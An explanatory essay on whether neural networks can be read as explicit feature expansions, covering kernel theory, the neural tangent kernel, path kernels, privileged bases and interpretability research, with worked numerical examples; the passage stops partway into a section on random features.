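# Whether neural network internals can be read as explicit feature expansions

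## What would it mean to read a network as a feature expansion?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, billions of them in a large model. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the settings until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the individual settings, so a finished network comes without a description of how it gets from input to output.

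A feature expansion writes a function as a weighted sum of listed features, where a feature is a number that depends on the input. For example, an estate agent might price a home by adding a fixed amount per square metre and subtracting a fixed amount per kilometre from the station. This rule has two features, floor area and distance, and anyone can read it. Two fields look for similar descriptions of neural networks. Kernel theory, a part of the mathematics of machine learning, supplies expansions that match a network exactly or nearly, but their features usually have no names. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, looks for short lists of features that people can name and check.

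### Layers, activations and the last weighted sum

A network is a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. The multipliers in these sums are the weights. One sum together with its nonlinearity is a neuron, and the list of numbers a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation. A common nonlinearity is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, many layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

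A tiny network shows the parts. Its inputs are the temperatures x₁ and x₂ of two rooms, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with output f(x) = h₁ + h₂.

If the rooms are at 21 and 18 degrees, the activation is (3, 0) and the output is 3. If they swap temperatures, the activation is (0, 3) and the output is still 3. The network computes the size of the temperature gap. An obvious name for the first neuron is "how much warmer the first room is", and for the second, "how much warmer the second room is".

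The last step of this network has the form

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x),

which is the general form of a feature expansion. Here there are two features, φ₁ = h₁ and φ₂ = h₂, and both weights equal 1. The rule φ that turns an input into the whole list of features is a feature map. *Neural Network vs. Kernels*, an introductory tutorial, makes this point for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output): seen from its last layer, the network is a weighted sum whose features are the activations.

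Adding layers makes φ more complicated, but the output is still a weighted sum of features. The last hidden layer's activation is the feature map, and the final weights are the coefficients. A language model, which scores every possible next word, has one set of final weights per word, all applied to the same features. For earlier layers, the input to each neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, but the network's output is not, because more nonlinearities come in between.

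Any network can be written as a feature expansion, even one with a single feature, since we can take f itself as the feature and give it weight 1. That expansion explains nothing about the network. The open question is whether the values of the entries of φ, or of some rewriting of φ, track something a person can describe and check.

"Some rewriting" allows very different descriptions of the same network. In the two-room network, we can replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum s = h₁ + h₂, which is the size of the gap, and their difference d = h₁ − h₂, which is the signed gap x₁ − x₂. The output is then 1·s + 0·d. Both pairs of features carry the same information and are easy to name, but the network adds two detectors in the first description, while in the second it passes on one quantity and ignores the other. Any network can be rewritten this way. If A is any invertible matrix, then w·φ(x) = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ(x)),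 where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, so changing the weights can compensate for any invertible linear mixing of the features and keep the output the same.

Interpretability researchers usually expand a layer's activation rather than the output. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the activation as a sum φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + …, in which each feature has its own direction vᵢ in activation space. They stress that the features may be highly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to activation is linear. At the last hidden layer, this expansion also gives one for the output, in which feature i has weight w·vᵢ, where w is the output weight vector. The sum can include more directions than the layer has neurons. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for cases where a layer stores more features than it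 has dimensions.

### What a kernel leaves open

Kernel theory starts from a similarity score for two inputs, called a kernel. The kernel k(x, z) equals the inner product of the two inputs' feature maps, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A standard example is k(x, z) = (x·z)². For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the inner product x·z is 3 + 2 = 5, so the kernel value is 25. Multiplying out the square gives x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂², which can be split in several ways into a list of features for x and a matching list for z.

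| Feature map | At x = (1, 2) | At z = (3, 1) | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) | (1, 2√2, 4) | (9, 3√2, 1) | 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 |
| (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²) | (1, 2, 2, 4) | (9, 3, 3, 1) | 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25 |
| (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂, x₁² + x₂²)/√2 | (−3, 4, 5)/√2 | (8, 6, 10)/√2 | (−24 + 24 + 50)/2 = 25 |

The map in the bottom row is the map in the top row rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of its outer two entries. Any other rotation would also leave the inner products unchanged, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. That is, (Qφ(x))·(Qφ(z)) = φ(x)·φ(z) for every rotation Q and every pair of inputs x and z. There are infinitely many rotations, and nearly all of them produce entries that mix x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² in proportions that have no familiar name.

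The kernel doesn't fix the length of the list either. The entry √2·x₁x₂ can be replaced by two copies of x₁x₂, as in the four-entry map, or by n copies of √(2/n)·x₁x₂ for any n. The kernel does determine the smallest possible length, which is three here, and the family of functions that weighted sums of the features can express, which is every function of the form ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂². Any two feature maps with the same kernel differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, once the shorter list is padded with zeros.

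People who use kernels for prediction rarely mind any of this, because they use kernels to avoid listing the features. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the kernel (x·z)⁴ has no feature map with fewer than 183,181,376 entries, but computing its value takes only an inner product of two 256-number vectors and a fourth power. Kernel methods therefore predict with f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), a weighted sum of similarities to n stored examples. This sum is also a feature expansion, in which each feature is the similarity to one stored example. To fit the coefficients, a kernel method needs only the targets and the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values for all pairs of inputs in the dataset. For the two inputs above, the Gram matrix has rows (25, 25) and (25, 100), whichever of the kernel's feature maps is used.

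This ambiguity matters a lot for reading networks, though. Dividing the gap s and the signed gap d by √2 makes the pair a reflection of the two neurons h₁ and h₂. The two lists then have the same kernel, so the Gram matrix gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for how similar two networks' activations are, has the same limitation. As Godfrey, Brown and colleagues note in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), CKA with the ordinary inner product as its kernel stays the same under any rotation of the activations. Two layers can therefore match perfectly on this score without having any neuron in common.

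Naming features therefore requires an assumption from outside the kernel, and researchers mostly use three. The first is that features are sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero for any one input. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as long lists of features, are based on this assumption. The second is that the nonlinearity makes the neurons' own axes special. The third is that altering a feature should change what the network does.

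These assumptions can favour different features, even in the two-room network. Sparsity favours the neurons, since at most one of h₁ and h₂ is ever nonzero, while s and d are both nonzero whenever the temperatures differ. The nonlinearity also favours the neurons. But if features are chosen by their effect on the output, the natural list contains only s, because raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount changes d but not the output.

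Even a reasonable assumption can be too weak to identify features. Features are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions single them out, so that every correct method finds the same ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that methods which only try to reconstruct activations cannot identify features in this sense, because any invertible remixing of the features reconstructs the activations equally well. If one solution has a feature for speech and another for music, an equally good solution has features that each blend the two. Preferring sparse solutions rules out some alternatives, but several different sparse lists can score about equally well, so they conclude that sparsity alone does not guarantee identification. They propose using more varied data, such as examples in which speech changes while music stays the same, or making more explicit assumptions.

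### Why a ReLU layer has preferred axes

Whether individual neurons are worth studying depends on the operations around them. Elhage and colleagues start with a language model's word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and have no nonlinearity applied to them. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that come next are multiplied by M⁻¹, the coordinates change but the model's outputs don't. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the seventh coordinate stands for, and Elhage and colleagues say that the space lacks a privileged basis. Directions in the space can still have a meaning, like the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", but researchers have to find them by some method other than inspecting each coordinate.

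ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately, so its output depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the two weighted sums entering a ReLU layer are (−1, 1). The layer outputs (0, 1). If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (−√2, 0), and the layer outputs (0, 0). No later matrix can recover (0, 1) from this, because every matrix sends (0, 0) to (0, 0).

Godfrey and colleagues work out how much freedom various nonlinearities leave by finding which invertible matrices applied before the nonlinearity have an equivalent matrix after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only those that reorder the neurons and multiply them by positive numbers do. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, allows only reordering. They also prove a converse for ReLU: if every permitted operation maps a finite set of directions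 to itself, each direction in the set must lie along a neuron's axis. So one can recover the neuron axes from the layer's symmetries alone, without the weights.

The effect is visible in trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer image classifier, transformed the numbers entering one of its ReLU layers, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reordering and rescaling did much less lasting harm to accuracy than a random rotation. They also used network dissection, a procedure that counts how many units in a layer match a concept from a fixed list. In ResNet-50, an image network, the count fell as they rotated the axes away from the neurons. It stayed level in a modified ResNet-50 without the ReLU at that point, and it rose with rotation in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there. This pattern is what the algebra predicts, although the comparison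 is imperfect because the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units to begin with.

Two networks can each have preferred axes without having the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the connection could be any linear map plus a constant, the hybrid was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, the loss in accuracy was under 10% at all but one of the layers they tested, which is small for such a restricted connection but not negligible. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) confirms that trained networks' representations are not rotationally invariant. But it also finds that, after the best one-to-one pairing of neurons, two trained networks resembled each other less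 than two untrained ones did, except at the narrowest widths.

Training can introduce preferred axes even where the function has none. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses LoRA, an efficient way of adapting a trained network that adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. The space between the thin matrices is linear, so any invertible change of coordinates there leaves the function unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent also treats rotated versions of that space alike. Adam, a very common training algorithm, adjusts each parameter's step size separately, and under the settings the paper studies, it treats versions of the space alike only if they differ by reordering the axes or changing their signs. Adam may therefore give the space preferred axes.

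Even where the architecture favours the neurons as a basis, features may not align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues treat such a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. They still expect many neurons to respond to several unrelated things, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

### Two meanings of "feature"

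So far, "feature" has meant any entry of a feature map, named or not. Researchers use the term less consistently, which accounts for part of the disagreement over whether networks have readable features.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, compare the two main uses of the word "feature". In deep learning theory, the usual feature map is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. It has one entry per parameter, and its kernel is the neural tangent kernel. "Feature learning" then means that this kernel changes during training. In interpretability, features are parts of the network, such as directions in activation space, that correspond to concepts people understand. Kunin and colleagues consider the first definition precise but of limited use for interpretation. They find the second fruitful but think it lacks a proper mathematical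 form. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly call interpretability as a whole largely qualitative. They list assumptions it tends to leave implicit: that features are directions, that one can locate them in particular components, that each matters for only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones.

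The two meanings differ in more than rigour. A theorist who shows that a network "learned features" has shown that its kernel changed, and the kernel is the same for a list of features and any rotation of it. So the result can be correct even for a network in which nobody could name a feature. To Elhage and colleagues, for example, cat and car are two features, while cat+car and cat−car look like mixtures. Yet the second pair is, up to scale, a rotation of the first with a reflection, so the kernel gives no reason to prefer either pair. Interpretability researchers want a definition of "feature" that picks out the first.

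Researchers have had trouble defining a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes mixtures such as cat+car. The second, properties that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They tentatively settle on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular.

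The word "feature" is also ambiguous within interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the two-room network, the neuron h₁ is a vehicle and the first room's extra warmth is its content. This distinction separates the question of what a network represents from the question of which parts represent it.

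The two traditions meet in places. Kunin and colleagues apply the theorists' notion of a feature to modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), a task that interpretability researchers have studied closely. Their theory predicts that a two-layer network with a squaring nonlinearity learns waves of particular frequencies one after another, starting with the one that has the largest coefficient. Each of these features can be named by its frequency.

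### Rewriting, naming and use

To say that a network "is" a feature expansion may be to make any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that one can rewrite the network as an expansion. This is true by construction for the last hidden layer. For kernel expansions that only approximate a network, testing the claim means measuring the error. Being able to rewrite a network this way does not show whether a person could read the result.

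A much stronger claim is that some expansion is short and has features that people can describe in words. To test a description, we can use it alone to predict the feature's values on new inputs, then compare the predictions with the actual values. An expansion can be short because it has few features in total or because few of them are nonzero on any given input. A list of a million features is too long to read through, but a person can still follow what happened on an input if only twenty of them are nonzero.

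Whether the network computes with those features is a separate question, which naming them does not answer. In the two-room network, the signed gap d has a clear name and can be calculated exactly from the activation, but its weight is zero, so changing d while holding s fixed does not affect the output. Joshi and colleagues describe the same distinction in research on language models, using a chatbot's refusals as their example. If a layer's activation predicts whether the chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activation changes how often the chatbot refuses, then the layer affects refusals under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, because other pathways might also produce it.

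Published work often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" to levels of causal strength, but some authors may use such verbs loosely by convention, so the figure is better evidence of how papers word their claims than of mistaken results.

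Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct list. Biologists describe the same organism in terms of molecules, cells and organs without asking which description is the true one, and a network might likewise have several good decompositions that serve different purposes. This makes non-uniqueness less of a problem, but on their view each decomposition must still be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard the two-room network has two acceptable expansions, since predicting the output requires only s, while working out what happens when the first neuron fails requires h₁ and h₂.

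## Is a trained network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine computes a weighted sum of the similarities between an input x and stored training examples, usually with a constant added. The coefficients α₁, …, αₙ may depend on the training data but not on x. If we could rewrite a trained network in this form, we would have a feature expansion covering all of its layers, and the well-developed theory of kernel methods would apply to it.

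Whether we can treat a trained network as a kernel machine depends mostly on how far training moves its parameters (its weights and biases). If they barely move, the network is close to a kernel machine, and we can compute its kernel before training starts. In most networks they move further, so we have to compute the kernel from the training run or the finished network.

### One feature per parameter

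Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters before training. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope measures how fast the output on x changes as that parameter increases. For small moves we can simply add up the effects:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This linearisation is an explicit feature expansion. Its features are the entries of the gradient, its weights are the changes in the parameters, and the untrained network's output is an extra term with weight 1. The formula is linear in the parameters, but each feature can still be a complicated function of the input.

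The neural tangent kernel is K(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(z; θ). Two inputs have a high kernel value if the parameter changes that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. Researchers call the kernel "empirical" when they compute it from a finite network.

A network with a single neuron computes f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), which equals awx when x and w are positive. Its features are its slopes with respect to a and w, which are wx and ax, so its kernel is K(x, z) = (w² + a²)xz. At a = 1 and w = 2, the network computes 2x, its features are 2x and x, and its kernel is 5xz. If training changes the parameters to a = 2 and w = 3, the linearisation predicts 2x + 2x + x = 5x, but the network computes 6x. The missing x comes from the product of the changes in a and w, which the linearisation omits. The kernel also changes, to 13xz. A smaller change, to a = 1.1 and w = 2.1, produces a much smaller error: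 the prediction is 2.3x and the true output is 2.31x. The kernel is then 5.62xz.

The slope with respect to a is also the neuron's activation. In any network, the gradient entries for the final weights are the activations of the last hidden layer. The tangent features therefore include the features of the last-layer expansion, plus one more for every parameter in earlier layers.

### Why very wide networks can be lazy

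A single neuron's weights have to change a lot to change the output much, but in a wide layer many small weight changes can add up to the same effect. Suppose m neurons feed the output f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ aᵢReLU(wᵢx). Every wᵢ starts at 2, half of the aᵢ start at 1 and the other half at −1, so the output is 0 and the kernel is again 5xz. To raise the output to 5x by moving along the gradient, each aᵢ has to rise by 2/√m, and each wᵢ has to move by 1/√m, up if its aᵢ started at 1 and down if it started at −1. The kernel then becomes (5 + 5/m)xz, which is 6.25xz with four neurons but only 5.0005xz with 10,000, for the same change in output.

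Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and proved a general version of this result. Their networks start from random weights, with a scaling like the 1/√m above, and train by gradient descent with small steps. As the layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends on the architecture but not on the random starting weights, and it does not change during training. If the network trains on squared error, its average prediction over random starts then matches that of kernel regression, the standard method of fitting the coefficients α to the targets.

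Researchers call this the lazy regime. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) splits it into two conditions. Each training step must change the output by about as much as the linearisation predicts, and the gradient features must stay about the same as before training. The large move in the one-neuron example violates both conditions.

Width does not guarantee laziness, since under other scaling rules even infinitely wide networks change their features. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also matters. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, study cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. This loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the parameters must keep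 changing. For two-class problems, they prove that at some point in training the kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by at least λ/(2n²) on some pair of inputs, where n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel's Gram matrix. The bound does not depend on width, so it still holds for wider networks if training continues indefinitely.

The result matters more for theory than for everyday practice. The guaranteed gap shrinks with n², so it is tiny for a large dataset, and a wide network stays close to its limit early in training. In the MNIST test (handwritten digits, sorted into odd and even), Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), far longer than normal.

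In regression, where a network predicts a number, small experiments agree with the infinite-width theory. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 with the infinite-width kernel on a smooth function of five variables. The gap between their predictions shrank consistently as width grew. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) reports a notable gap at small widths that gradually shrinks as width grows. But agreement at large widths does not show how well the limit describes a particular network. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites three studies that found considerable deviations in finite networks, and develops a method for calculating finite-width corrections.

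### The path kernel

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) presents a theorem that does not require large width. The theorem lets the kernel change during training and adds up its values over that time.

The proof is short. Suppose gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, and let Lᵢ′ be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on training example i. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the output on any input x changes:

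df(x)/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′(t)·Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Each training example pushes the output on x, and the push is stronger if the network is doing badly on that example or if x is similar to it. Adding up all the pushes gives the trained network:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′(t)·Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training. Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over the training run. Multiplying and dividing each term by P gives

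f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ·P(x, xᵢ),

which looks like a kernel machine. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −Lᵢ′ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ.

This weighting makes aᵢ depend on x. Suppose training lasts for two units of time, and for one training example −Lᵢ′ is 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second. The tangent kernel between this example and input x is 1 in the first unit and 3 in the second. For input z, it is 3 and then 1. The path kernel is therefore 4 for both inputs. But the example adds 4·1 = 4 to the output on x and 4·3 = 12 to the output on z, so its coefficient aᵢ is 1 for x and 3 for z. In a true kernel machine, aᵢ would be the same for both inputs, so the example would add the same amount to each output.

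Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients and the starting term depend on x, but argues that the coefficients still act much like example weights in an ordinary kernel machine. This dependence matters because, if coefficients could vary freely with the input, a single stored example would be enough to express any function. Setting a₁(x) = f(x)/k(x, x₁) gives f(x) = a₁(x)·k(x, x₁) wherever the kernel is not zero. The training run determines the coefficients in the theorem, so they cannot vary freely, but they can still contain much of what the network has learned.

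Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence on x difficult to interpret and prefer to stop one step earlier in the proof. In their reading, it is the network's rate of change at each moment that is exactly a kernel machine. They also extend the theorem to steps of finite size, which adds an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

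Another option is to include the loss slopes in the kernel, which makes every coefficient equal to −1. Domingos mentions this, and Chen and colleagues used a related construction in 2021. But a kernel must be symmetric, and here swapping the two inputs changes the value, because the loss slope belongs to the stored example and not to the new input. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) reject the 2021 construction for this reason in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*.

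Domingos concludes from the theorem that deep learning may not discover new representations of data, since it relies on the gradients of a predefined function. This does not follow, because only the form of the function is fixed in advance. Each Kₜ uses the parameters that training has reached by time t, so the path kernel itself depends on the data. In a lazy network, the path kernel is just a multiple of the starting kernel. In other networks, training can change the features, and the path kernel averages over those changes.

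### An exact version for finite networks

Bell and colleagues remove both the infinitely small steps and the varying coefficients, though only for some networks. Real training jumps from one set of parameters to the next, so they draw a straight line between the two sets. They take the training examples' gradients at the start of the line, because those gradients determined the jump, and average a new input's gradient along the whole line. The inner products of the training gradients with this average, summed over all the jumps, exactly reproduce the change in the network's output.

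In general, the result is a sum of many kernel machines, one per training step, each with its own coefficients. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss slopes stay constant throughout training. Under squared error the slopes change because they are proportional to the remaining error. For cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues get constant slopes by treating the last operation, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss on an example is then minus the log-probability of its correct class, so the slope is −1 for that class and 0 for every other class. The network must also give the same output for all inputs before training, which they ensure by setting the final layer's weights to zero.

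The changing errors are still present, but inside the gradients, which shrink as the network becomes confident about an example's correct class. The coefficients are constant because the kernel itself depends on how well the network fitted each example at each stage of training.

Bell and colleagues tested the construction numerically on a network with one hidden layer, trained to separate three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The kernel machine matched the network's outputs to within machine precision. They also tested a convolutional network, a standard type of image network, on MNIST. There the match depended heavily on how finely they averaged the gradient along each line, and accurate predictions required averaging over as many as 200 points per step. The earlier path kernel corresponds to using a single point.

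These classifiers are therefore kernel machines, but we can write the kernel down only after training the network and saving its parameters at every step. The kernel is also not unique. As Bell and colleagues point out, we could replace each straight line with a path that changes one parameter at a time and get a different expansion with the same outputs.

### Using the kernel from a single moment

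A kernel taken from one moment of training would be much simpler than a record of the whole run. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) describes what some researchers call the "empirical NTK hypothesis", the conjecture that regression with a network's own tangent kernel approximates the function the network has learned, even if training was not lazy. Experiments on image classifiers partly support this conjecture when the kernel is taken late enough in training.

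Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much the kernel changes during training. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared kernels from two points in training by treating each Gram matrix as a list of numbers and computing one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which ignores overall scale. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs and more slowly afterward. It kept changing even in a run with a constant learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

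Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at each stage. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and then trained only the linearised model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave less than about a third of the error from linearising at the random start. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 essentially matched the error of a full 200-epoch run. The comparison somewhat favours the linearised models, because the researchers stopped training them when test error was lowest.

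Large training steps don't seem to explain the poor performance of the early kernels, even though the infinite-width theory assumes small ones. When Fort and colleagues continued ordinary training from the same early epochs at a very low learning rate, it still beat the linearised version. The advantage disappeared after the first few epochs.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, took kernels from networks at various stages of training and used each to fit a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The tasks were telling 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters, and one convolutional design had about a million. On cats and dogs, and for fully connected networks on the digits, the classifier was much more accurate with the trained kernel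 than with the initial one. For convolutional networks on the digits, the initial kernel already worked well, so there was less room for improvement.

For much of training, the support vector machine using a kernel taken from the network was more accurate than the network itself, which caught up only later. Long takes this to mean that a network learns its kernel first and then learns to use it. In most cases, a classifier using only the last hidden layer's activations did nearly as well as one using the full gradient, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the small part of the gradient for the final weights.

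*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a kernel machine using a trained network's kernel, fitted to the same training examples, is nearly as accurate as the network. But it also reports that no single fixed kernel reproduces how networks improve with more data.

Similar accuracy is only limited evidence that a network and a kernel machine classify inputs the same way, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. In one of Long's experiments, the support vector machine was more accurate than the network at telling 3s from 8s, even though the network had almost no training error. The network had evidently not found the widest-margin boundary for its own kernel.

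### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning, which briefly trains a network on a new task after it has trained on a large dataset, is a more favourable case for the lazy picture. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether the kernel taken before fine-tuning predicts the outcome on several image recognition tasks. Kernel regression came within 6 percentage points of real fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues ran the test on RoBERTa-base, a language model with more than 100 million parameters that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with few training examples, and posed each as a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, for instance, the model might have to complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". These are some of their accuracies with 64 examples per class and ordinary gradient descent, averaged over five random choices of examples:

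| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.8 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 86.8% | 85.6% | 1.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8% | 67.3% | 5.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7% | 60.4% | 8.3 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 11.8 |
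| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 15.4 |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the prompt, the text they add around the blank, matches the model's pretraining. If the blank is a natural one to fill, the pretrained model can nearly do the task, so its parameters need to change only a little. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which provides little information about the task. When they removed the prompts and added a new output layer instead, the gap grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been only 3.

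They also checked the two conditions for laziness directly. The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, but only eight of those also consistently met both conditions. On QNLI, for example, the kernel could often solve the task, but linearising the model recovered too little of the improvement from fine-tuning. So a kernel can do well on a task without describing what fine-tuning did to the network.

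Even the count of eight depends on thresholds that Malladi and colleagues chose by hand. They counted the linearisation as good if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is lenient. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model, fine-tuned on a handful of examples at a time. It makes a lazy account of light fine-tuning plausible but does not extend to pretraining.

### What a reader gets from the equivalence

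An expansion over training examples is attractive because a person can look at the examples. Domingos argues that it makes deep networks much easier to interpret, because the weights become a sum of contributions from the training data. Courtois and colleagues found that the kernel helped explain a network's predictions in simple, low-dimensional problems, but was less helpful when they trained a network to recover a shape from its boundary.

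Bell and colleagues looked at which training points contributed to the predictions in their three-cluster problem. The contributions did not follow distance from the new input, and some points near class boundaries contributed more than others in their class. They concluded that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation. These contributions show where in the training data a prediction came from, but not which property of the input the network responded to.

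The expansion over gradient entries is even harder to read. For RoBERTa-base it has more than 100 million features. Each is defined precisely as the slope of an output with respect to one parameter, but almost none has a description in words. Lin calculates that storing their values for a language model with 100 million parameters would take 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs. She looks for named features in the kernel's main eigenvectors instead.

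The gradient features also depend on the network's parameters, not only on the function it computes. In the one-neuron network, the settings a = 1, w = 2 and a = 4, w = ½ both give the output 2x. The first setting has the features 2x and x and the kernel 5xz, while the second has the features ½x and 4x and the kernel 16.25xz. Someone who saw only the network's outputs could not tell which list of features was right.

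## What does training add to a fixed feature expansion?

In a lazy network, training only chooses the weights on features that are fixed at random initialization. In most networks, training also changes the features. Kernels taken from trained image classifiers generally predict much better than kernels taken before training, so the features must have improved. One way to measure the benefit is to compare an ordinary network with one whose features cannot change.

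### Random features

Take a network with one hidden layer, pick its first-layer weights at random and freeze them. Training then adjusts only the final weights a₁, …, aₘ in

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ is the nonlinearity. This is a feature expansion with m features, none of which depends on the data.

Rahimi and Recht introduced random features in 2007 to speed up kernel methods. The Gram matrix for a million examples has a trillion entries, while a table of 1,000 random features for each example has a billion. The inner product of two inputs' random features, divided by the number of features m, approximates a fixed kernel, and the approximation improves as m grows. The original features were cosines, but other nonlinearities also work. For ReLU features with standard normal weights and no biases, the approximation approaches 0.5 for an input of length 1 paired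 with itself, and 1/(2π), or about 0.16, for two such inputs at right angles.

With enough random features and a suitable nonlinearity, we can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. ReLU features need the random constants bᵢ for this. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, a sum of ReLUs without constants is always a linear function plus a symmetric one, so it can't approximate a curve like u³ closely. This approximation guarantee assumes a fixed number of inputs and doesn't limit how many features or examples are needed.

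### One direction among a hundred inputs

Suppose each input x is a list of 100 numbers and the target is (u·x)³, where u is an unknown direction. When we multiply this out, x₁³ has the coefficient u₁³, x₁²x₂ has 3u₁²u₂, and x₁x₂x₃ has 6u₁u₂u₃. The expansion has 100·101·102/6 = 171,700 monomials, all of degree three, but the 100 numbers in u determine every coefficient.

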